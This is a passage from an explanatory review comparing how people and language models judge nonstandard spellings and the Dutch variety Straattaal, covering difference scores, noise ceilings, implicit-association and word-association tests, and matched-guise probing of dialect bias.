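For both people and GPT-5, the two kinds of typo lower ratings of carefulness most and formality least. This makes sense because a writer who types "certianly" probably didn't check the message but hasn't chosen a casual style. It also fits earlier work on human readers in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, which separates typing slips from deliberate mannerisms and describes errors as possible signs that a writer lacks conscientiousness or ability.

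A model that simply penalised every unfamiliar spelling would not produce this pattern. The larger of the two Gemma models came closer to penalising them all alike. It lowered its carefulness ratings by 38 points for a dropped g and 39 for swapped letters, although participants had treated the two quite differently.

People treated typos as a relatively weak sign of youth, but GPT-5 did not. Participants guessed that writers who made typos were 7.6 years younger than writers of the conventional versions, compared with about 12 to 13 years for the other five types. GPT-5's guesses fell by 10.5 to 12.9 years for all seven types, and a typo lowered them about as much as a dropped g did. Participants may have reasoned that anyone can make a typo, while they associate "gr8" with a particular generation, though the ratings alone can't confirm this.

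The variant spellings also lowered GPT-5's carefulness ratings more than people's, by an average of 62 points across the seven types, compared with 42. The difference was clearest for digits, as in "gr8", which participants rated as very informal but not especially careless. Only lengthened sounds lowered participants' carefulness ratings less, whereas GPT-5 rated digits as the most careless type after the typos.

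Most models seem to separate formality from carefulness less than people do. In the human data, tweets' average formality and carefulness ratings correlated at 0.69, and the correlation was higher for ten of the twelve models. Claude was one of the exceptions, at 0.65, but it could still misjudge individual tweets. When "exactly" was misspelled as "excatly" in "That's exactly how I feel about that", Claude's formality rating fell by only 2.6 points, while the human average fell by 32.7.

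A sociolinguist using GPT-5's ratings to generate hypotheses would have correctly predicted that typos affect perceived carefulness more than perceived formality. They would also have predicted that typos make writers seem about as young as deliberate respellings do, and only the human ratings show that this is wrong.

### How far the results extend

The experiment covers one language, which is plentiful in training text, and Nguyen and Rosseel expect that agreement may be lower in other languages. The human raters were online workers from one country, not a representative sample of its population. Nguyen and Rosseel think that instructing the models to answer as people of particular ages or backgrounds might have brought the ratings closer together.

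Three attributes also cover only part of what a spelling can suggest. A model that correctly predicts how "workin" affects formality could still be wrong about friendliness, region or social class. The experiment did not vary the account either, although some participants remarked that it matters whether a tweet comes from an organisation or a private person.

The experiment used an open guise, so it can't show how people or models react to a spelling that nobody has pointed out. A model processes every character, but without the tags it might give a word like "certianly" little weight in its rating. Nguyen and Rosseel suggest repeating the experiment without side-by-side versions or highlighting.

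All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones. The correlations may well be higher for newer models, but the results for the Llama family are a reason to test this. OpenAI's models improved only slightly on difference scores, from 0.462 for GPT-4 to 0.512 for GPT-4o and 0.524 for GPT-5.

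## Why a high correlation can hide disagreement

GPT-5's raw ratings correlated with people's at 0.845, but its difference scores correlated with theirs at only 0.524. A model can reach a high raw correlation just by rating conventional spellings higher than unconventional ones, even if it gets every comparison between "gr8" and "workin" wrong.

### The same order, opposite effects

In this invented example, people and a model rate the formality of four pairs of tweets from 0 to 100.

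| Word that varies | People: conventional | People: unconventional | People: drop | Model: conventional | Model: unconventional | Model: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly / certianly | 80 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| weekend / wknd | 75 | 30 | 45 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| working / workin | 70 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| great / gr8 | 65 | 10 | 55 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The human and model ratings put the eight tweets in the same order from least to most formal: gr8, workin, wknd, certianly, great, working, weekend, certainly. Spearman's correlation for the raw ratings is therefore exactly 1.

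The model puts the four drops in formality in the opposite order from people, whose ratings drop least for "certianly" and most for "gr8". The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 / (4 × 15) = −1. A sociolinguist who relied on the model would conclude that typos reduce formality more than digits do, but people's ratings show the reverse.

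Other common checks would not have revealed the problem. Both sets of ratings average 48.75, and Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances between ratings as well as their order, is 0.98 for the raw ratings. The two versions of each tweet are about 50 points apart, but the drops in people's ratings differ from one another by at most 15 points, so the large gap hides the small differences.

Difference scores have weaknesses too. They contain the error of two ratings and don't entirely remove the effect of content. Participants rated "Oh how cool" only 50.4 for formality, so no respelling of it could have matched the 60.5-point drop for "2morrow".

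### Scores without any knowledge of particular spellings

Nguyen and Rosseel included a baseline to show how much of the raw correlation comes from the gap between conventional and unconventional spelling. They randomly scored each tweet with unconventional spelling 0 or 1, and each tweet with conventional spelling 99 or 100. Averaged across the three attributes, the baseline's correlation with people's responses was 0.717 for raw ratings and −0.059 for difference scores.

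The random choice between neighbouring scores lowers the baseline's raw result, because it shuffles the tweets within each group. A rule that scored every unconventional tweet 0 and every conventional tweet 100 would reach about 0.80, not far below GPT-5's 0.845.

Such a rule does even better on Pearson's correlation. When a rule has only two values, the squared correlation is the share of the variance in human ratings that lies between the two groups. People's average formality ratings for the groups are 44.2 points apart, so the variance between the groups is (44.2/2)², or 488, while the variance within them averages about 54. The correlation is therefore √(488/542), or 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.95 for carefulness and 0.89 for age, for an average of 0.93. The two-number rule would therefore have beaten both GPT-4o, which averaged 0.913, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which averaged 0.905.

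Nguyen and Rosseel also replaced each unconventional spelling with invented words that look like English. For example, a model might rate "What are you miing?" instead of "What are you doin?" next to the conventional version. They then compared the model's ratings with people's ratings of the real spellings. GPT-5 still had a correlation of 0.796 on raw ratings, but its correlation on difference scores was −0.012. The larger Gemma model's raw correlation hardly changed, from 0.762 with real spellings to 0.757 with invented words.

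This control also provides evidence in the models' favour. If GPT-5 were simply reacting to unfamiliar strings of letters, its agreement on difference scores should have persisted with invented words. It disappeared, so the 0.524 must reflect something about the actual spellings.

### What else a correlation leaves out

Even a perfect correlation on difference scores would not show that a model gets the size of an effect right. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest such correlation, yet unconventional spellings lowered its formality ratings by an average of only 21 points, compared with 44 for people, and its carefulness ratings by 53 points, compared with 42. Someone using DeepSeek would conclude that these spellings affect carefulness far more than formality, although the two effects are about equal in people's ratings.

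A model whose ratings correlate highly with people's on one set of texts may still react differently from people when those texts are changed slightly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with thirty short descriptions of behaviour, in which a few letters or words of each were changed to alter its meaning. People and four models rated how ethical the behaviour was on a scale from −4 to 4. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original descriptions, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

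One description has someone cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, and the reworded version changes the purpose to shaving him. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all thirty descriptions, rewording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. Newer models may well handle these examples better, but nobody could have predicted the failure from the near-perfect correlations on the original descriptions.

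A correlation also reveals little about how the answers are distributed. Most of GPT-5's ratings for formality and carefulness were multiples of five, and Llama 3.1 gave only multiples of ten. People's answers did not cluster this way, perhaps because they moved a slider while the models typed a number. Rounding can hide a small effect, since a model that answers only in tens may give the same score to two versions that people rate three points apart. When Nguyen and Rosseel had GPT-5 rate formality and carefulness from 1 to 5 instead, its correlation on difference scores fell only from 0.524 to 0.502, so the correlation does not reliably show how coarse the answers are.

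Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 people and 16 models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as "a chiseled jawline". The models' answers clustered between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, while people used the scale more evenly. Among the open models, the versions trained to follow instructions generally gave ratings closer to people's, but their correlations with those ratings were not consistently higher. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which human and model averages correlated almost perfectly but differed on most scenarios.

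Averages also leave out how much people disagree with one another. The next table gives the standard deviation of each tweet's ratings, averaged over all tweets.

| Attribute | People | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality (points) | 17.4 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 16.9 |
| Carefulness (points) | 18.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Age (years) | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

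The narrow spread of a model's ratings can make effects look much larger when they are measured in standard deviations. Unconventional spelling lowers people's carefulness ratings by 2.3 standard deviations, but lowers GPT-5's by more than 15. The small Llama model's spread for formality is close to people's, but that doesn't make it a better stand-in for them, because its correlation on difference scores was only 0.277.

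A researcher may also want to know which variants divide opinion, as -in did among Campbell-Kibler's listeners. People largely agreed about the formality of "See you 2morrow", with a standard deviation of 11.1, but were more divided over "It will certianly help", at 21.4. Nguyen and Rosseel correlated the models' standard deviations with people's to see whether both varied most on the same tweets. For raw ratings, the highest correlation was 0.300 and GPT-5's was 0.241. For difference scores, none was above 0.189, and GPT-5's was −0.054.

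Some of this weakness is due to noise, because a standard deviation calculated from 22 ratings is uncertain by two or three points. Even so, a sociolinguist has little reason to use these models to find contested variants.

Claude links formality and carefulness about as closely as people do, but its age guesses differ from theirs. People's age guesses correlate more strongly with formality (0.86) than with carefulness (0.71), and Claude's show the reverse (0.71 for formality and 0.83 for carefulness). The gap between the two kinds of spelling inflates all of these correlations, so difference scores would be a better basis for calculating them.

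### Repeated runs are not extra people

The standard error of an average is *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings and *s* is their standard deviation. With about 22 ratings per tweet, the standard error is 3.7 points for people's formality ratings and 1.4 for GPT-5's. GPT-5's smaller standard error does not mean that its average is close to people's.

For the tweet with "excatly", Claude's average formality rating was 47.4 and people's was 36.0. With Claude's usual spread and 22 runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 45 to 50. A thousand runs would narrow it to between 47.1 and 47.7, still more than eleven points above people's average.

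*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, warns that counting repeated runs as participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of answers.

The effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of answers. Suppose a researcher collects 200 answers, 50 from each of four prompt wordings, and answers to the same wording correlate at 0.5. The effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per wording and ρ is their correlation. Here it is 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about eight.

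Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose a way to decide how many simulated answers to use. They start with questions that people have already answered and find how many simulated answers they can add before the confidence intervals miss the human averages too often. From this number they estimate how many human respondents the model is worth. For American opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people. For school mathematics questions, all eight models they tested were worth about 20 or fewer. Because the number depends on the model and the type of question, speaker evaluation would need its own estimate.

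A model's ratings can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had GPT models rate metaphors in two separate sessions. When they used the API with the temperature at 0, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.20 to 0.79. GPT-3.5's familiarity ratings for Italian metaphors correlated at 0.98 with its own earlier ratings and at 0.20 with people's.

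### How high the correlation could go

Human averages contain noise, because another 22 participants would have given somewhat different ratings. So even a model that predicted the whole population's averages exactly would not have a correlation of 1 with the averages from one study. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation such a model could be expected to reach.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest correlation a model could reach with the average human ratings as √((*V* − *N*)/*V*). *V* is the variance of the average ratings across items. *N* is the part of *V* due to noise, calculated by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averaging across items. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each.

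The square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between the average ratings of two similar groups of raters. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of a large set of speech recordings into two groups. The predicted correlation was 0.798, and the actual correlation was 0.801.

Nobody has published such a ceiling for the spelling data's difference scores, but Nguyen and Rosseel do report how well participants agreed. They correlated each participant's difference scores with the averages of the other participants, and the mean results were 0.394 for formality, 0.416 for carefulness and 0.253 for age. (For raw ratings, the figures were 0.787, 0.769 and 0.667.)

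Nguyen and Rosseel warn that GPT-5's figure of 0.524 isn't directly comparable with the lower human figures, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 agrees with people better than people agree with one another. The human figures compare one person with a group, while GPT-5's figure compares the average of many runs with a group. Averaging removes much of the noise from GPT-5's ratings, but the single participant's ratings aren't averaged.

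A rough calculation can turn the human figures into a ceiling. This one is only an illustration, and it assumes that all participants are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Let *r* be the correlation between any two participants. The reliability of an average of *k* participants, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another *k*, is then

*R*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

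and the expected correlation between one participant and the average of *k* others is √(*r* × *R*ₖ). For formality, this must equal 0.394 when *k* is about 21, which gives an *r* of about 0.19. The average of the 22 or so participants who rated each tweet then has a reliability of about 0.83, and the ceiling is √0.83, or about 0.91.

The same steps give ceilings of about 0.92 for carefulness and 0.83 for age. GPT-5's average over the three attributes, 0.524, is about 59 per cent of the average ceiling. If the assumptions hold, noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of the shortfall.

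The true ceilings could be much lower. Each participant rated only seven pairs for each attribute, which is very little data for a correlation. Different people also rated different tweets, so if some tend to give larger differences than others, the averages contain noise that the calculation leaves out. Nguyen and Rosseel say it is still unclear how strongly a model's difference scores could correlate with people's. Applying Cumlin's formula to the individual ratings would give a better estimate.

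The calculation also suggests that if GPT-5's correlation for formality alone were also 0.524, the average of two or three participants' difference scores would predict the other participants' scores about as well as GPT-5 does. A researcher who can recruit even ten people for a pilot would probably learn more from them than from GPT-5 about which spellings reduce formality most.

A ceiling also depends heavily on the number of raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, found a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating, slightly below the estimate for the tweets. The ceiling there would be 0.366 with one rating per photograph, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. A correlation of 0.5 would be excellent if each photograph's score were the average of two people's ratings, but mediocre if it were the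 average of twenty.

Reaching the ceiling is a much higher standard than doing as well as one person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports both for ratings of how fluently language learners speak. With 80 raters, the ceiling was about 0.99, but a single trained rater had a correlation of only 0.62 with the group. A model could easily beat a typical rater and still predict the average rating much less well than the ceiling allows. Random variation in the model's own answers lowers the attainable correlation further, so *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) sets the ceiling at the square root of the product of human reliability and model reliability.

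### What to report beside a correlation

Most of these figures can be calculated from the existing individual ratings and a few extra model runs. They can't establish construct validity, because human and model ratings can match even when the scale doesn't measure the attitude the researcher has in mind.

- The correlation on difference scores as well as on raw ratings, with the number of pairs and a confidence interval.
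- The correlation for a simple rule that only separates the two kinds of variant, and for invented forms in place of the real ones.
- The average effect for people and for the model in the units of the scale, along with the typical size of the model's error.
- A histogram of the individual answers, which shows rounding and avoidance of the ends of the scale.
- The standard deviation of the ratings for each item, and whether people and the model vary most on the same items.
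- The correlations between attributes, calculated from difference scores.
- The numbers of models, prompt wordings and runs, listed separately, with error bars that don't treat runs as people.
- The noise ceiling, the number of human ratings per item behind it, and how well a single participant predicts the others.

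## Attitudes to a Dutch street variety, tested directly and indirectly

In November 2026, a year after the spelling experiment, Oldenhof and colleagues published a comparison of people and models that covered a whole variety instead of single spellings. The variety is Straattaal ("street language"), which many young people in Dutch cities use. In Straattaal, money is "doekoe", a house is "osso" and a shoe is "patta". Linguists call it a multiethnolect because people from several ethnic backgrounds share it. *Straattaal: Processen van Naamgeving en Stereotypering*, or *Straattaal* (2006) for short, draws on fieldwork in Amsterdam-East to show how people reproduce, and sometimes renegotiate, negative ideas about the variety and its speakers.

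The main question was whether people and models connect Straattaal with a migration background, which means roughly having parents or grandparents from another country. Participants rated the variety on sliders, and they also did a timed sorting task without being asked for their opinion.

### Sorting words against the clock

The sorting task was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. McKenzie writes in *Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes and Language Attitude Change* that sociolinguists have adopted it because they are increasingly aware of the limits of self-report and hope to measure more deeply embedded evaluations.

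In the Straattaal version, a word or a first name appears on the screen and the participant presses one of two keys to classify it. The four categories are Straattaal words, Standard Dutch words, names that suggest a migration background and names that don't, so each key serves two categories. In one half of the test, "doekoe" and "Fatma" share one key, and "geld" (money) and "Thomas" share the other. In the other half, "doekoe" shares a key with "Thomas". Someone who strongly connects Straattaal with migration should find the first arrangement easier, and so respond faster and make fewer mistakes.

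A participant's D-score is the difference between the average response times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times:

*D* = (*M*ₕₐᵣdₑᵣ − *M*ₑₐₛᵢₑᵣ) / *SD*,

where "easier" means the arrangement that fits the stereotype. Suppose a participant takes 800 milliseconds on average when Straattaal shares a key with the migration names and 1,100 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 300. The D-score is then 1. Scores run from −2 to 2, and a negative score means that the person was faster in the arrangement that goes against the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues left out responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than ten seconds, and added 600 milliseconds for each mistake.

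The 83 participants in the analysis had a mean D-score of 0.99, which is a strong association. On the 0-to-100 sliders, they placed Straattaal 45 points closer than Standard Dutch to the "with migration background" end and evaluated it 44 points more negatively.

Individuals' D-scores and migration ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.39). This may be because quick associations and considered opinions are partly separate, or because of noise. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) report that when people take the test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.50 on average. This is high enough for comparing groups but too low for judging one person. Correcting for that much noise raises the correlation between D-scores and ratings only to about 0.19/√0.50, or 0.27,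 so noise in the IAT probably doesn't fully explain why it is weak.

Even in a timed test, people may not respond from association alone. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes a shortcut called recoding. In a test that pairs flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, participants can ignore the categories in the easier half and sort everything by whether it is nice. Recoding can produce a significant score even when the categories are not associated.

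The Straattaal test may allow a shortcut of this kind, because "doekoe" and "Fatma" both look less traditionally Dutch than "geld" and "Thomas". A participant who sorted by how Dutch the items look would be fast in one half of the test without using any belief about who speaks Straattaal. Oldenhof's team prevented several other shortcuts by excluding words connected with crime, drugs or sex and by balancing the names for age, gender and length, but they could hardly remove this one.

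### A word test for models

Researchers can't measure how strongly a model links two concepts by timing its answers, at least not in the way they might with a person. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore turned the IAT into a written task in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. Later researchers call this task the LLM Word Association Test. The prompt contains a list of words and two names, and the model has to write one of the names after each word.

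In the Dutch version, the names might be Ayoub and Dennis, and the list mixes Straattaal words with their Standard Dutch equivalents. The score is the proportion of Ayoub's words that are Straattaal, plus the proportion of Dennis's words that are Standard Dutch, minus 1. If a model gives Ayoub five Straattaal words and one Standard Dutch word, and gives Dennis the reverse, it scores 5/6 + 5/6 − 1, or 0.67. A perfectly stereotyped assignment scores 1, an even mixture scores 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype scores −1.

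Bai and colleagues called what their test measures implicit bias because models that looked fair on direct tests did badly on it. When a question did not give enough information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time. Yet in one word test it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models, stereotyped associations appeared for 19 of 21 topics. Similarly, some people sincerely support equality but still show a bias on the IAT, although Bai and colleagues did not claim that the mechanisms were the same.

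Oldenhof and colleagues first checked whether thirteen models knew enough Straattaal to be tested. Even the best, GPT-5.1, correctly defined only 36 per cent of 228 words. They kept the eight models that defined at least 15 per cent, then dropped GEITje, a model built for Dutch, because its judgements of which names suggest a migration background were opposite to people's. Dropping it was sensible, since nobody could interpret its word test, but it also means that the remaining seven models had already passed one test of agreement with people.

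All seven models paired Straattaal with the migration names more often than not, but their scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and the other four were between 0.41 and 0.67. Naming the two varieties and the two kinds of name in the prompt raised the scores by 0.36 on average, an effect that researchers had already found with German dialects.

When the analysis included only the Straattaal words that a model could define, the scores fell slightly, by 0.08. So the models assigned many words to Ayoub without being able to define them. They may have learned who uses a word without learning its meaning, as people sometimes do, or they may have reacted to strings of letters that don't look Dutch. Testing invented words, which Nguyen and Rosseel used as a control in the spelling experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

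### The slider ratings compared

The models also did the slider task, typing numbers instead of moving a slider. This is the closest comparison in the study, because people and models had nearly the same instructions and questions. The table gives the difference between the ratings of Straattaal and Standard Dutch, with positive numbers in the direction of the stereotype. (The Randstad is the belt of cities in the west of the Netherlands that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam.)

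| Straattaal compared with Standard Dutch | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More migration background | 45.3 | 49.6 | −2.3 |
| More negative evaluation | 44.4 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Younger | 42.0 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Lower social class | 36.4 | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| More connected with the Randstad | 29.1 | 6.6 | 16.8 |
| More male | 25.3 | 9.3 | 19.7 |

For the separate ratings of the two varieties, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.37 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1. For difference scores, which exclude agreement that comes only from telling the varieties apart, the correlations ranged from −0.54 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.71 for GPT-5.1. The figures in the table reproduce both of these values.

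These correlations cover only six attributes. A random ordering of six items would reach 0.71 or higher about 7 per cent of the time, so even GPT-5.1's result is weak evidence that it ranks the contrasts as people do. The spelling experiment, with seventy pairs, gives a much more reliable estimate of this kind of agreement.

The models' averages in the table also pool three kinds of prompt. A third of the prompts told the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, a third as someone who doesn't, and the rest assigned no role. When told to answer as users, the models rated Straattaal much more favourably, which lowers their average for negative evaluation. Some of the gap between 9.9 for GPT-5.1 and 44.4 for people therefore comes from the assigned role. A correlation based only on prompts without a role would be a fairer test.

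### Forty people take the models' test

The word test uses materials similar to the IAT's, but a person could do it slowly, on paper. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore wanted to know what people do when they take it. They recruited forty native speakers of Dutch, eight of whom said they used Straattaal, and asked them to assign six Straattaal words and their six Standard Dutch equivalents to two names. Each person took the test four times, with a male or a female pair of names and with or without labels identifying the varieties and the groups.

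The average score was 0.84, close to those of Claude and GPT-5.1. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant gave every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background and every Standard Dutch word to the other. (These are tests, not people, so they don't show how many participants sorted perfectly every time.)

So many perfect scores suggest that participants noticed the two kinds of word and then applied a rule. A rough calculation supports this. An average of 0.84 means that people placed about 92 per cent of the words according to the stereotype. If they had decided about each of the twelve words independently, with that same probability, only 37 per cent of the tests (0.92¹²) would have been perfect, which is about 59 tests rather than 100. Differences between people would also produce some extra perfect scores, so the calculation is not conclusive.

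The labels made no difference to people's scores, although they had raised the models' scores considerably. People may have already worked out the categories without labels, but the test design could also explain the result. Each participant took labelled and unlabelled tests in random order, with the same twelve words each time. Anyone who saw a labelled version first knew the categories in later tests, and seeing the words again could encourage participants to answer by a rule. Each participant's first test would be better evidence, because a model also starts every prompt afresh.

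Oldenhof and colleagues also observe that people sorted more consistently than models did, and suggest that models produced more graded associations for individual words. That may be right, but people sorted only six Straattaal words, which an earlier group had recognised easily, while the models sorted 75, including many that most of them couldn't define. A fair comparison of consistency would use the same short list for both.

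### Indirect without being implicit

Much of the confusion here arises because psychologists use the word "implicit" in two ways. It can describe a measure that gets at an attitude without asking about it, or a mental process that runs automatically. Greenwald and colleagues prefer the first meaning, partly because researchers can agree more easily on whether a question is direct than on how automatic an answer is. In sociolinguistics, Oldenhof and colleagues use "implicit" for automatic processing and "indirect" for the way of asking.

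The word test is indirect because nobody asks the participant or the model what they think of Straattaal speakers. But it gives people enough time to see what the task is about and decide how to respond. If people sort deliberately, a high score isn't evidence that they have an automatic attitude, and the same score from a model can't be interpreted that way by analogy. The claim that the test measures implicit attitudes then lacks construct validity, but the scores are still useful as a record of which names a model pairs with which words.

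It is harder to say what the test does measure in people. Oldenhof's team conclude that in this design it is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes. If so, people's scores should correlate with their slider ratings, but there was no significant correlation. This isn't strong evidence against their conclusion, because there were forty participants and so many perfect scores that the scores varied little. Still, someone could get a perfect score just by recognising which words are Straattaal and knowing who is thought to use them, whatever their own attitude.

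The two measures were more closely related in models. Across models and assigned roles, word-test scores correlated with migration ratings at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the categories. When the prompt named them, the first version of the paper gives the correlation as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another. If the calculation used seven models in three roles, the p-value printed beside 0.67 fits 0.67 better than 0.73. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people have partly separate automatic and deliberate processes, while a model uses the same learned associations for both tasks.

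That is plausible, but the figures are not good evidence for it. The human correlation of 0.19 was calculated across individuals, nearly all of whom made the association strongly, whereas the model correlations were calculated across systems as different as Claude and Qwen, in roles that the researchers chose in order to change the answers. Wider variation tends to produce higher correlations, even if the two tasks are related in the same way.

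Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs compared to humans*, have more confidence in the word test. They favour word-association methods because these "specifically target implicit rather than explicit bias" and closely resemble the way researchers measure implicit bias in people. The experiment with forty people weakens the second reason, since an untimed word test no longer resembles the IAT.

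A better defence is that the test can predict what models do, even if it doesn't measure anything automatic. Bai and colleagues found that its scores were better than an older measure, based on a model's internal representations of words, at predicting stereotyped decisions, such as which of two candidates a model recommends for a secretarial job.

Indirect tests can also reveal associations that direct questions miss. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Most of the models tested on Straattaal associated it with migration in both direct and indirect tests. Developers train models not to insult groups, but linking a multiethnolect with migration partly describes who speaks it, so this training is less likely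 to suppress the link in direct answers.

### Does reasoning make a model deliberate?

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer. If a model's quick answer were like an automatic association, this reasoning might act like deliberation and weaken the association. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with the word test on fifteen stereotypes. Reasoning reduced Claude's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. The GPT score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini's score barely changed, and Llama's stayed at 0.46.

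Their second experiment counts against a simple split between automatic and deliberate answers. It used words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but usually appear near unpleasant words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so its effect on Claude's stereotypes was not a general weakening of learned associations. Perhaps reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise a stereotype and apply what it learned about stereotypes in later training.

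Oldenhof and colleagues ran their models with reasoning set at or near the minimum, so the same models might score differently at other settings. They leave this question for future research. A researcher who repeats the word test should report the reasoning setting along with the prompt and temperature.

### Insiders, real and simulated

The researchers asked the models to answer as users and non-users of Straattaal, so the models' answers can be treated as predictions about people. They did not design the study to test such predictions, but their human participants also included both groups. The next table shows how much more stereotyped or negative the non-users' slider ratings were than the users'. A minus sign means that users gave the more stereotyped or negative ratings. The intervals are approximate and based on the published standard errors.

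| Attribute | Models: outsider minus insider | People: outsider minus insider | 95 per cent interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | 68 | 21 | 6 to 36 |
| Migration background | 13 | −10 | −23 to 3 |
| Youth | 14 | −7 | −16 to 1 |
| Lower social class | 14 | −5 | −16 to 7 |
| Male gender | 22 | −8 | −18 to 3 |
| Randstad | −41 | 11 | −2 to 24 |

The models correctly predicted that insiders would think better of Straattaal than outsiders would, but made the difference more than three times too large. The prediction was not very new, since earlier research had already found that people often favour their own variety. The size of the error matters because every model, when told to answer as an insider, rated Straattaal more positively than Standard Dutch, which real insiders apparently did not do. The average for all 83 participants and the 21-point gap between the groups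 together imply that insiders rated Straattaal about 30 points more negatively than Standard Dutch.

The human ratings suggest that Straattaal users like the variety more than others do but still rate it below the standard language. A researcher who had only the models' answers might have concluded instead that these users reject the standard's prestige. This mismatch resembles the misportrayal that Wang and colleagues found when models were used to answer for demographic groups.

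For the other five attributes, the models' ratings changed significantly with the role, while the human groups did not differ significantly. The human results are weak evidence that no difference exists. Of the 83 participants, 21 gave inconsistent answers about whether they used Straattaal, which left 20 insiders and 42 outsiders. With groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 12 to 18 points, depending on the attribute, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

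But the human results do count against the models' specific predictions. On all five attributes, the human estimate is in the opposite direction from the models', and the models' figure falls outside the human interval. For example, the models predicted that insiders would connect Straattaal with the Randstad 41 points more strongly than outsiders would, but the human data are hard to reconcile with an insider lead of more than about 2 points.

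Those intervals account for chance, but not for differences in age and gender between the groups. The insiders were younger on average than the outsiders (27 against 33), and 14 of the 20 were men, compared with 19 of the 42 outsiders. Either factor could explain some of the differences in the results, or the lack of them. Being a Straattaal user may also not be a stable identity. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that some of the inconsistent participants may have understood the term differently after seeing the words in the test, or may use the variety only in certain company.

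A follow-up would need to define "insider" before recruiting and include many more insiders. Detecting a 10-point difference in the migration ratings would take about 87 insiders and 87 outsiders, based on the rule of thumb for comparing two groups and the spread implied by the published standard error.

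## Experiments on models alone

Oldenhof and colleagues gave people and models nearly the same tasks. Many other researchers borrow a sociolinguistic method, run it only on models, and compare the results with what earlier studies found in people. They don't need human participants to study how models treat speakers of a dialect, which is a serious question now that employers use AI to screen applicants. But some of these papers also compare models' prejudice with people's, and their experiments are much weaker evidence for that comparison.

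### Matched-guise probing

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that much of this work follows. They studied how models judge speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar. In "they be feelin too real", for instance, "be" marks something that happens habitually. They took 2,019 tweets in this variety, each paired with a Standard American English version, and put every version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". Then they recorded the probability the model gave to trait words such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

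The score for a trait word *x* is an average over the *n* pairs:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log [*P*(*x* | African American English tweet *i*) / *P*(*x* | Standard tweet *i*)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after a tweet in African American English and 0.001 after its Standard version, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the score. A positive score means the word is more strongly associated with African American English. Like a difference score, it cancels out whatever makes a word common or rare in general, so it can't show whether the model gives "lazy" a high probability as a description of anybody.

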